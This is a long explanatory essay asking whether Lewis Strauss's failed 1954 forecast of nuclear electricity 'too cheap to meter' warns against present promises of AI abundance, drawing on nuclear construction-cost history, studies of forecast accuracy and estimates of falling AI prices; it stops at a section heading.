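# Does the 1950s promise of nuclear power "too cheap to meter" warn against promises of AI abundance?

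## What Strauss predicted, and how his phrase entered the debate about AI

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programme, predicted that the next generation would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". Nobody ever got that electricity, and critics of nuclear power have quoted the line against the industry for decades. In the 2020s Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began to speak of "intelligence too cheap to meter". This came with the larger promise of AI abundance, which is that AI will make most goods and services, not only AI itself, cheap and plentiful. Sceptics reply that people heard a similar promise in 1954, and optimists respond that Strauss had no prices to go on, whereas AI is already on sale and its price is falling.

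### The speech

Strauss spoke in New York on 16 September 1954, at a dinner of the National Association of Science Writers. It was the association's twentieth anniversary, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, and the New York Times headlined its report the next day "Abundant Power From Atom Seen". Five Nobel prizewinners were among the guests, according to a photo caption in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock. The article gives the fullest account of what Strauss meant.

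The famous passage opens with results that Strauss credited to "15 short years", presumably the years since the discovery of fission: transmutation of the elements, unlimited power, tracer atoms for studying living cells, and the secret of photosynthesis, which he thought scientists were about to uncover. He then said that "our children" would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. They would know of great regional famines only from history, and would travel over the seas, under them and through the air at great speed and with little danger. They would also live far longer, as disease yielded and people came to understand why they age.

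Strauss had attached a disclaimer. A serious governmental body "ought not to indulge in predictions", he told the science writers, but "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition". Wellock suspects that Strauss really believed he could step out of the chairman's role for a few minutes and that people would later remember the difference, but they didn't.

Power is "too cheap to meter" when it is so cheap to supply that measuring each customer's use is not worth the trouble. People often misread the phrase as "free". A few days after the dinner, on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, Strauss said power would be too cheap to meter "just as we have water today that's too cheap to be metered". A household without a water meter still pays for its water, through a flat charge or through taxes, because somebody has to build the reservoir and mend the pipes, but it doesn't pay more when it uses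 more.

Electricity that is "too cheap to meter" in this literal sense could still come with a large bill. Atomic Insights' *Too Cheap to Meter*, a defence of Strauss from a pro-nuclear site, describes a scheme in which each customer would choose a maximum level of power and pay a fixed fee for having it available, much as people pay for cable television. A device on the line would stop anyone from drawing more than they had signed up for. A nuclear utility could in principle adopt that scheme now, and its customers might pay the same as before. But the public in 1954 understood the phrase to mean that electricity would cost next to nothing. People still use it in both senses when they apply it to AI.

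### Fission or fusion

Defenders of nuclear power argue that Strauss was talking about fusion, the joining of light atoms, which has yet to supply commercial power. Every working nuclear power station runs on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, complained that the quotation had "plagued" the industry and said that Strauss had meant fusion. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had made the case at length in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. On this account, Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, and left the source of the power unnamed because the programme was secret.

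Wellock searched Strauss's papers for evidence that he meant fusion and found none. The staff's suggestions for the address were about the civilian reactor programme, the new Atomic Energy Act and medical isotopes. The speech dealt with the discovery of fission, the uses of its products and the economics of fission power. Secrecy could explain why Strauss never mentioned fusion at the dinner, but it is a much weaker explanation for what he said in the radio broadcast. Reporters there asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", the old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast and added that the day might be "close at hand. I hope to live to see it." When he first spoke about fusion in public, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very". The forecast was about fission, and Strauss, who died in 1974, expected it to come true soon.

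Strauss's defenders are more convincing when they argue that he did not speak for the industry. Utility executives disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", since fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make prices harder to explain to customers. Its editors added that utilities would welcome many more homes "with a meter in each and every one". James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, recalled that nobody took the statement very seriously.

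Others made similar predictions. William Laurence, the New York Times science reporter, attended the dinner and later wrote that all signs pointed to nuclear fuel so cheap, within a decade, that only hydroelectric power could compete. That was a forecast about the price of fuel, which is much safer than one about the price of electricity. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom President Eisenhower had appointed to the AEC, went further in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) noted that reactors were only fifteen years old, and that for most of that time the effort had gone into making plutonium. Given a decade of large-scale industrial work, he wrote, their economics would "undoubtedly" improve by far. He expected engineers to move beyond fission and to stop using reactors to boil water for steam turbines, a practice he compared to building the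 first cars to look like buggies. He concluded that in a few decades "energy may be free – just like the unmetered air" (reprinted in Fabius Maximus, *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, 2018). Von Neumann hedged with "may" and made the outcome depend on better machines than anyone had, but his claim was still stronger than Strauss's, and it came from one of the ablest scientists alive, in an otherwise gloomy essay.

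### From electricity to intelligence

The phrase entered the debate about AI by way of the internet. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) traces it to early internet utopians, including Stewart Brand, who described information as cheap to distribute, copy and recombine, even "too cheap to meter". The writer Chris Anderson later applied the phrase to digital goods in general.

In September 2024, Altman published an essay predicting "massive prosperity" from AI, and on the same day told an interviewer that he did not mean "intelligence too cheap to meter" literally but thought it "a nice aspiration", as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* reported. He also wrote in the essay that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource, mostly for the rich. By June 2025 he was more confident, and declared intelligence too cheap to meter "well within grasp" in *The Gentle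 Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He told readers who found that crazy that the AI of 2025 would have sounded even crazier to people in 2020, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. Techmeme's headline summarized the same essay as predicting abundant intelligence and abundant energy in the 2030s. A month later, Altman said at the Federal Reserve that "we're about to deliver".

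Then in March 2026, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock, Altman described intelligence as a utility "like electricity or water", which people would buy from OpenAI "on a meter". He still wanted it to be too cheap to meter, a phrase he said he was borrowing from the energy industry, where it "didn't quite work". The meter counts tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies usually bill by the number a customer uses. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, which poked fun at the remarks, explains that if demand outruns computing capacity, the companies must either raise the price of a token or turn customers away. To make intelligence cheap, Altman therefore needs an enormous and expensive building programme.

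Strauss used water as an example of something nobody bothers to meter, but Altman, oddly, uses it as an example of something people buy by the meter. Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT's Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence* highlights a line from the 2025 essay in which Altman expects the cost of intelligence to "converge to near the cost of electricity". If he is right, the price of AI can't fall below the price of electricity, which Strauss wrongly predicted would be too cheap to meter.

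### The two arguments

In 2024, Axios compared Altman's essay with early forecasts about steam, electricity, cars and the internet, rather than nuclear power. Those technologies all changed the world but did not solve its stubborn problems as their promoters had predicted. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil does make the nuclear comparison in his history of "hype and failure" in invention (Smil, 2023). The book's description at 49th Shelf's *Technology & Engineering History* lists fission, the airship and supersonic flight among inventions that failed to dominate as promised, and AI among the subjects of present overpromising. Human Shaped Problems' *The Meter* asks who abundant energy is for, using the example of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor, next to the one that partly melted in 1979, closed in 2019 because it was unprofitable. Its owners are now reviving it for 1.6 billion dollars,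 and all 835 megawatts will go to Microsoft for its data centres.

Spelled out, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. In 1954 the head of the US nuclear programme promised that a new technology would make electricity too cheap to meter.
2. Engineers got the technology to work, and electricity stayed dear enough to meter.
3. The heads of AI companies now make a promise of the same kind, and they need investors to believe it.
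4. Promises of this kind, from people in this position, usually fail.
5. So AI abundance will probably not arrive.

Some replies dispute the second premise. A reviewer in American Affairs thought the cases in Smil's book showed human ingenuity more than failed innovation. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues in *America's AI future rests on nuclear power* that the technology never failed and that America made it needlessly expensive. Neither reply does much to defend Strauss's prediction, since electricity never became as cheap as he said it would. But AEI's argument suggests that the failure resulted from one country's choices, which would make it a weaker precedent for AI.

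The more common reply is about evidence. At the Federal Reserve in July 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025), in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*, reported, Altman based his confidence on a figure: OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" by more than a factor of ten each year for five years. That is an appeal to a cost curve, the record of what a technology costs per unit over time or over cumulative output. The optimists' case is then:

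1. Strauss had no cost curve to go on, because in 1954 no American utility was yet selling nuclear electricity.
2. AI is in wide use, and its cost per unit has fallen steeply for years.
3. The fall will continue until intelligence costs almost nothing.
4. Intelligence goes into nearly everything people make and do, so cheap intelligence will make most goods and services cheap.
5. So AI abundance is likely.

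The first two premises are about the past, and anyone can check them. The third and fourth are the contentious ones, and they are forecasts even when they extend a measured curve. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu reviews the past predictions of well-known futurists. He writes that Alvin Toffler's reasoning relied partly on the belief that exponential progress must continue, and that Toffler often declared a trend important just as it was about to stop.

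### Does one failed forecast count against another?

The crudest form of the warning omits most of this and is just that Strauss's famous forecast failed, so the promises of AI abundance will fail too. One way to test it is to look at what else Strauss predicted that evening.

| Strauss's forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity too cheap to meter | Utilities still meter homes and charge by the kilowatt-hour | Wrong |
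| Great regional famines known only from history | China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions; famine struck Ethiopia in the 1980s, Somalia in 2011 and Sudan in 2024. Death tolls since the 1960s have been far lower than before | Wrong, though the world moved his way |
| Fast, safe, effortless travel over and under the seas and by air | Flying became routine and very safe, and trains run under the English Channel. Supersonic airliners came and went, and jets fly about as fast as in 1960 | Mostly right, except on speed |
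| Far longer lives, and an understanding of ageing | US life expectancy at birth rose from about 70 years to about 79; scientists still disagree about why people age | Partly right |
| The secret of photosynthesis about to come out | Melvin Calvin won the 1961 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for tracing the path of carbon through it, using radioactive carbon | Right |

These scores are rough, and "effortless" and "far longer" are open to interpretation. But they are enough to show that the failure of the electricity forecast would have been a poor guide even to the other forecasts in the same speech. Strauss's clearest miss was in the field he was in charge of, which is awkward for anyone who trusts insiders. His forecasts about air travel and medicine, where he had no special standing, turned out fairly well, even without cheap nuclear power.

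Another problem is that people remember "too cheap to meter" because it failed. To learn anything about forecasts in general, one has to take a whole set of them and count how many came true.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, did this for a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to arrive by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) describes how eight experts independently rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (1) to "What were they thinking?" (5), with an average of 2 or better counting as accurate. About 45 per cent passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, so on the natural reading they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser points out, though, that nobody polled other experts in 1967 and that many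 items were too vague to judge cleanly. Independent judges matter here, because forecasters who scored themselves have reported higher rates. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues gave themselves about 67 per cent and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent, and he described the Albright panel's result as "a little cold water".

The average hides wide differences between fields. Computers and communication did especially well in Albright's results. The best-rated items included cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst included two items on human hibernation and one on nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power. This is probably encouraging for the claim that AI itself will be cheap, but AI abundance is also a claim about food, houses and medical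 care.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. "Reactors will work" is a prediction about a technology, while "reactors will make electricity almost free" is about its effects, as are predictions of AI abundance. Wise's findings give the sceptics' fourth premise a base rate, but a success rate somewhat under one half is too high to justify dismissing such predictions, though it is a reason to doubt them.

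### AI's own forecasts

Early predictions about AI also have a bad record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion forty years later. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down these statements and found that the hype was real but that later writers had exaggerated some of it. Minsky denied making the most notorious prediction attributed to him, which appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970 and promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Simon's line that within twenty years machines would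 be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent put human-level machines more than fifty years away.

Recent forecasters have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to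 solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Todd has long argued that AI would advance quickly, and he grades his own work along with other people's, so other scorers provide a useful check. They find a smaller gap over shorter periods. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows a median forecast for FrontierMath of 40 per cent against an actual 40.7. It also shows one serious underestimate, of 20 points, on a test of hacking skill. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they checked their own very fast scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, which they later revised to about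 75. Prominent sceptics have also been badly wrong. The commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue rose from 165 billion dollars that year to 201 billion the next, as Luu notes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

Anyone who discounts AI forecasts on the grounds that people in AI always exaggerate is relying on forecasts from the 1960s. But nearly all the forecasts that proved too low were about what the models could do or how much money AI companies would take in. The same forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who shared that expectation, reports that they were right.

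## Why nuclear electricity did not become cheap

### Fuel was a small part of the bill

In both nuclear and coal-fired power stations, heat boils water, and the steam turns a turbine that drives a generator. A nuclear station gets its heat from uranium in a reactor instead of coal in a furnace, but the utility still has to pay for the turbine, the cooling, the wires to every house and the staff. Cheap nuclear fuel could therefore save customers, at most, what they had been paying for coal.

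A member of the Atomic Energy Commission remarked that if power stations got their coal mined and delivered for free, a household's monthly bill would fall by "but twenty per cent", because the plant and the distribution system cost so much. Malcolm Gladwell repeated the remark in the New Yorker in 2009, in a hostile review of Chris Anderson's book *Free*.

The argument that free fuel would not make electricity free predates Strauss's speech. It appears in *Atomic Energy, a Source of Power or a Source of Trouble*, the draft of a talk from about 1947, apparently by the physicist Leo Szilard. With coal at ten dollars a ton, the price in England at the time, the draft puts the cost of electricity leaving a power station at about 9.5 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. With free coal, it would still be about 4.5 mills. The speaker concluded that even if atomic energy cost nothing, electricity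 made from it would cost more than hydroelectric power already did. He still expected atomic energy to displace coal eventually, even in the United States, a much more modest forecast than Strauss's.

On those figures, fuel makes up just over half the cost at the station. Its share of a household bill is lower, at 20 per cent, because American coal was cheaper than English coal and a household also pays for the wires.

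An input's cost share is the fraction of a product's total cost spent on that input. If fuel has a cost share of *s* and its price falls to a fraction *p* of its old level, the total bill falls to 1 − *s* + *sp* of its old level, provided nothing else changes. For example, if *s* is 0.2 and fuel becomes free, a ten-dollar bill falls to eight dollars. If the price of fuel only halves, the bill falls to nine dollars.

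Free fuel may not make electricity cheaper, because reactors cost more to build than furnaces. Suppose four dollars of the ten-dollar bill pay for the power station. If a nuclear station gets its fuel free but costs 50% more than the coal station, it adds two dollars to the bill, which cancels the saving on fuel.

So numbers the industry already had in 1954 showed that the literal forecast was out of reach. They don't explain why nuclear power later became more expensive than coal.

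### The first prices misled buyers

By the early 1960s engineers had settled on a working design, the light water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core. The small demonstration plants cost too much per kilowatt of capacity. Everyone expected larger plants to be cheaper, but no utility would risk building one. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how orders stopped until a congressional committee earmarked 20 million dollars to help pay for two full-size plants. Westinghouse sold these for about 180 dollars per kilowatt after the subsidy, while a coal plant cost between 110 and 160.

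In December 1963, General Electric (GE) agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy. The contract was turnkey, meaning that GE would deliver a finished plant at a fixed price and pay for any cost overrun. Westinghouse had to match the price. The two companies sold 13 plants this way, or 14 counting one with a capped price, before they stopped in 1966.

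The two companies lost heavily on the 13 plants. Utilities paid about 1.25 billion dollars for them, or about 54% of the 2.33 billion that an AEC cost model estimated they cost to build. Montgomery and Quirk call these estimates educated guesses, but executives at the two companies also told an earlier researcher that their combined losses were around a billion dollars.

Other utilities assumed that these prices reflected what the plants cost to build. Orders rose from 7 reactors in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and nearly all of the 1967 orders came without a price guarantee. Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*, written at the time, reports that nuclear plants made up half of the new steam-electric capacity that utilities announced in the first nine months of 1966, up from a quarter the year before. Some of the buyers were in regions with very cheap coal. The physicist Alvin Weinberg predicted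 that the reactors ordered in 1966 would make electricity for 25 per cent less than coal plants could.

Montgomery and Quirk collected the utilities' own estimates of what their plants would finally cost them, in dollars per kilowatt:

| Plants ordered in | Estimate in January 1968 | Estimate in January 1973 | Estimate in April 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966, turnkey | 125 | 157 | – |
| 1966, no fixed price | 129 | 277 | 429 |
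| 1967, nearly all with no fixed price | 148 | 319 | 539 |

The two groups of 1966 buyers expected to pay almost the same, but those without a guarantee paid far more. Inflation explains part of the increase, though general prices rose by only 67 per cent between 1968 and 1976.

Utilities ordered reactors before anyone could check the cost estimates against experience. When the first full-scale commercial plants started up at the end of the 1960s, utilities had already ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US energy department. About 45 utilities had bought or built reactors before Oyster Creek, one of those first plants, produced any power.

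Montgomery and Quirk doubt that GE and Westinghouse sold the first plants at a loss in order to trap customers. GE's engineers did expect to lose money on Oyster Creek, but they hoped to break even after three such plants as they learned to build them more cheaply. Most of the causes that Westinghouse later gave for its overruns, such as labour costs that rose by 30 per cent a year instead of 5, arose after the companies had stopped offering turnkey contracts. RAND's *Development and Commercialization of the Light Water Reactor, 1946-1976* likewise attributes the reactor's uncertain prospects to events that were "unforeseen when commercialization began". But there were warnings. GE told its shareholders in 1967 that commitments it had made to win acceptance for nuclear power were still hurting its earnings, and the president of the National Coal Association pointed this out.

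Utilities also had reasons not to examine the costs closely. State regulators let them earn a return on the capital they invested, so an expensive plant with cheap fuel could bring in more profit than a cheap plant with expensive fuel. Customers bore the extra cost, and AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto insurance policy for utilities that took up an experimental technology.

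### Costs rose as builders gained experience

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. The usual measure of this is the learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative output. If the first unit costs *C*, the *n*th costs *C* × *n*^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20 per cent, roughly that of solar panels, ten doublings cut the unit cost to about 11 per cent of its original level. The rate is negative when costs rise, and at minus 20 per cent, ten doublings make the product about six times as expensive.

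American reactors became more expensive to build as the country built more of them. Between 1972 and 1976, US nuclear capacity grew from about 14 to 40 gigawatts, or one and a half doublings, and the average reported cost of a new plant rose from 217 to 560 dollars per kilowatt. After inflation, the cost nearly doubled, a learning rate of around minus 55 per cent, meaning that real costs rose by about 55 per cent with each doubling of capacity. This calculation is crude and covers only four years, but Komanoff, in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, estimated that real costs rose sixfold over about fifteen years. He attributed most of the increase to the greater complexity and scope of new plants and to tighter regulation.

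"Negative learning" is a slightly unfair name for what happened in America, since it suggests that builders got worse with practice, when many of them had none. Of the 61 utilities that Gillespie and colleagues counted, 31 bought only one reactor, and only about one in ten managed its own construction. Plants also kept getting bigger, because engineers expected larger ones to cost less per kilowatt. Larger plants would have cost less if they had taken the same time to build, but they took so much longer that they cost more per kilowatt.

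France avoided most of these mistakes. It had one national utility, a few standard designs, stable rules and short construction times. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, calls the French nuclear programme arguably the most successful in any industrialised country, but found that its costs still rose. In constant francs, reactors installed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per unit of capacity as those from 1974. Escobar Rangel and Leveque later used figures from the French national audit office and found a smaller rise. They also found that builders learned from repeating the same model, and that costs rose when France moved to larger new ones.

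In 2016, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus published the widest comparison, covering the construction costs of 349 reactors, well over half of all those ever built, in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs rose much more slowly in most of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. The three concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* makes the same case for general readers, and calls it extraordinary to claim that people get worse at a job with practice.

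Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that Lovering and colleagues had chosen their data badly. The data included early demonstration reactors, which were small and expensive and so made later costs look better by comparison. The data also used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, a large part of the cost of a delayed plant. Both objections seem fair, but neither removes the difference between the South Korean and American records.

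The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, also ran late and over budget. Construction began in 2013, and they started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around 35 billion dollars, compared with an early estimate of 14 billion.

Nuclear power spread despite these problems. AIER gives its share of electricity generation as 19 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent worldwide. The share is about 70 per cent in France, where homes still have electricity meters. A technology can reach a large share of the market without becoming especially cheap, and a utility that already owns a reactor has good reason to keep running it, because most of the money went into building it. In the 1980s OTA, the US Congress's technology assessment office, found that some plants were producing reliable, low-cost electricity, but that no utility would seriously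 consider ordering a new one.

Given this mixed record, Smil's verdict on fission is easy to misread. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of Smil's book, explains that Smil sorts failed inventions into those that turned out harmful, those that fell short of their promise and those that never arrived. Smil puts fission in the second group, with the airship, and Rao accepts this. If the promise was electricity at next to no cost, fission did fall short of it in every country that tried. The pairing is still odd, because fission supplies a tenth of the world's electricity and airships carry almost nobody. Smil also anticipates the objection that "failed technology" is a poor label when success depends so much on the society that adopts the technology.

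### Was it the technology or the rules?

One explanation for the rising costs is the reactor itself. Each large reactor is a one-off construction project, built outdoors by thousands of people over many years, and a mistake in one system delays the others. The other explanation is regulation, driven by a loss of public trust. On this view, reactors were becoming cheap until the rules changed.

Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* argues for the second. In 1965 GE showed the Tennessee Valley Authority that a reactor could produce electricity for less than 3.7 mills per kilowatt-hour, about 3.2 cents in today's money. Devanney also cites Komanoff, a critic of the industry, whose figures for 1971 put the cost of a nuclear plant at 366 dollars per kilowatt and that of a coal plant without pollution controls at 346. Because nuclear fuel was cheaper, nuclear electricity would have cost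 less overall.

The timing partly supports Devanney. Montgomery and Quirk found that before 1970 costs rose mainly because the industry had taken on more work than it could handle. Manufacturers delivered pressure vessels late, workers were scarce, and AEC staff couldn't keep up with applications. After 1970 the main cause was changes to licensing that opponents of the plants had won, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. A utility that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited about a year, and one that applied in 1970 waited nearly three and a half. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the collapse, happened four years after American utilities had last ordered a reactor that they went on to build. It did raise costs for plants still unfinished.

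Delay is expensive whatever causes it, and Gillespie and colleagues concluded that the existing data can't show how much of it regulation caused. Eash-Gates and colleagues got further in 2020 by breaking plant costs into their parts. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising the workforce. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed. Regulation may have indirectly caused some of this low productivity, since crews lose time waiting for inspectors and redoing welds, but much of it looks like ordinary mismanagement of construction.

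South Korea and China are the best tests, because they build the same general kind of reactor under different conditions. South Korean plants cost about a quarter as much as American ones, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that construction costs in China fell by about half during the 2000s and have stayed roughly flat since. Both countries repeated a few designs with the same suppliers and kept their workforces busy. These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that reactors must get more expensive. But they don't show that regulation alone made the difference, because wages are lower in both countries, and French costs rose even though the rules were stable.

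Good management could make nuclear electricity much cheaper. AI Impacts starts from a price of 150 dollars per megawatt-hour for new American nuclear power and assumes that construction accounts for 80 per cent of it. If construction cost a quarter as much, the price would be 150 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 60 dollars. That is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour before delivery, which is cheaper than most coal power and about the same as gas power. Devanney estimates 3 to 4 cents for a well-regulated industry. Customers would still pay for electricity, and most of their bill would cover costs other than generation.

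### The lesson that AI's supporters draw

Some people who want AI to advance quickly see the history of nuclear power as a warning against caution. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the obstruction of civilian nuclear power perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and says that slowing AI will cause deaths. The American Enterprise Institute similarly complains that America made nuclear power needlessly expensive.

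The argument is serious, although its best evidence concerns health rather than prices. AI Impacts estimates that if the United States had moved a fifth of its electricity from coal to well-regulated nuclear power, it would save 16 billion dollars a year, about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity. The larger gain would be the prevention of something like 20,000 early deaths a year from coal smoke. If regulators held nuclear power back for no good reason, they did great harm, but they did not deprive anyone of free electricity.

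AI Impacts also concludes from this history that societies can turn down a profitable technology if they want to, so nobody should treat the arrival of any technology as inevitable. That is encouraging for people who worry about AI, but it is a risk for people counting on AI abundance, and falling prices would not reveal that risk in advance.

The case for deregulation also leaves out how much nuclear power depended on government support. The AEC paid for the early reactors, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. GE and Westinghouse had told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without such a cap. The lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues cite puts the cap's value at about $14 billion by 2005, more than the AEC spent on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

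## What AI's falling prices measure, and whether they can last

Utilities had to order reactors based on cost estimates, but prospective AI buyers can look up the price, which has fallen quickly for years. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers hold different things fixed.

### Pricing a fixed ability

Price lists alone are hard to interpret because the product keeps changing. OpenAI charged 60 dollars per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by February 2025 Google was charging 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that this is a 600-fold fall. The cheaper model is also far better. To account for the change in quality, researchers track the price at fixed capability, the lowest price at which any AI model reaches a given score on a given test.

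The research group Epoch AI did this in March 2025, in three steps:

1. Choose a test and a passing score, such as the score of the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.
2. Go through the models that reach this score in order of release, and keep each one that is cheaper than all the models before it.
3. Plot the natural logarithm of those prices against time and fit a straight line. If the line falls by *b* a year, the price is divided by *e*^*b* each year.

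For GPT-4's score on the science questions, the second step gives six prices:

| Date | Cheapest model at that score | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The actual first and last prices give a fall of about 27-fold a year, because the line starts above the first price and ends below the last. Neither rate shows that the price dropped almost 300-fold in fourteen months and then hardly moved for the next seven.

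The passing score was also low. GPT-4 got 33 per cent on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25. Still, GPT-4 was a useful chatbot, and text of roughly that quality is now very cheap. At the December 2024 price, exchanging 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) a day with a chatbot would cost 44 cents a year. No company would bother to meter that, so the promise of intelligence too cheap to meter has more or less come true for the AI of 2023.

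### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six tests and a range of scores. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, and Epoch was unsure that they would persist. Some of the trends are based on only four or five prices. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because the price of a token is a poor measure of what an answer costs when one model uses many times more tokens than another.

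Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues dealt with that problem in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by their price, and included reasoning models. For the cheapest models at each level of performance, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the gap between their result and Epoch's to the extra tokens, their larger sample and the dates, since their prices start in April 2024. The dates probably matter a great deal, because in the GPT-4 series above, the price fell 75-fold before that April and only about fourfold afterwards.

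They also tried to isolate the contribution of better software by using prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and credited the remaining drop, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. As an example of such an improvement, Du describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which cuts the computing per token about 18-fold.

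The average covers a wide range of rates. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A likely reason is that the first company to reach a high score has no competitors and hasn't yet worked out how to do it cheaply, so the price starts high. The evidence is weaker for software tasks, which matters because companies now pay so much for AI that writes code. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices for these tasks, and they are compatible with no fall at all.

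Du sorted models into market tiers by price and estimated how long prices in each tier took to halve. They took 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but no steady decline fitted the data for flagship models. The best AI could still be getting cheaper, because Du defines a flagship model as one that costs more than 5 dollars per million input tokens. A model whose price drops to 4 dollars leaves the tier, so the tier's average doesn't reflect the cut. Du's data do show that companies keep introducing expensive models, including one at 150 dollars per million tokens.

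| Study | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Price per token within a price band | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-range), no clear trend (flagship) |

The middle estimate seems the most useful, because customers use tokens only to get answers. Altman's claim of more than tenfold a year is a little above it.

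### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

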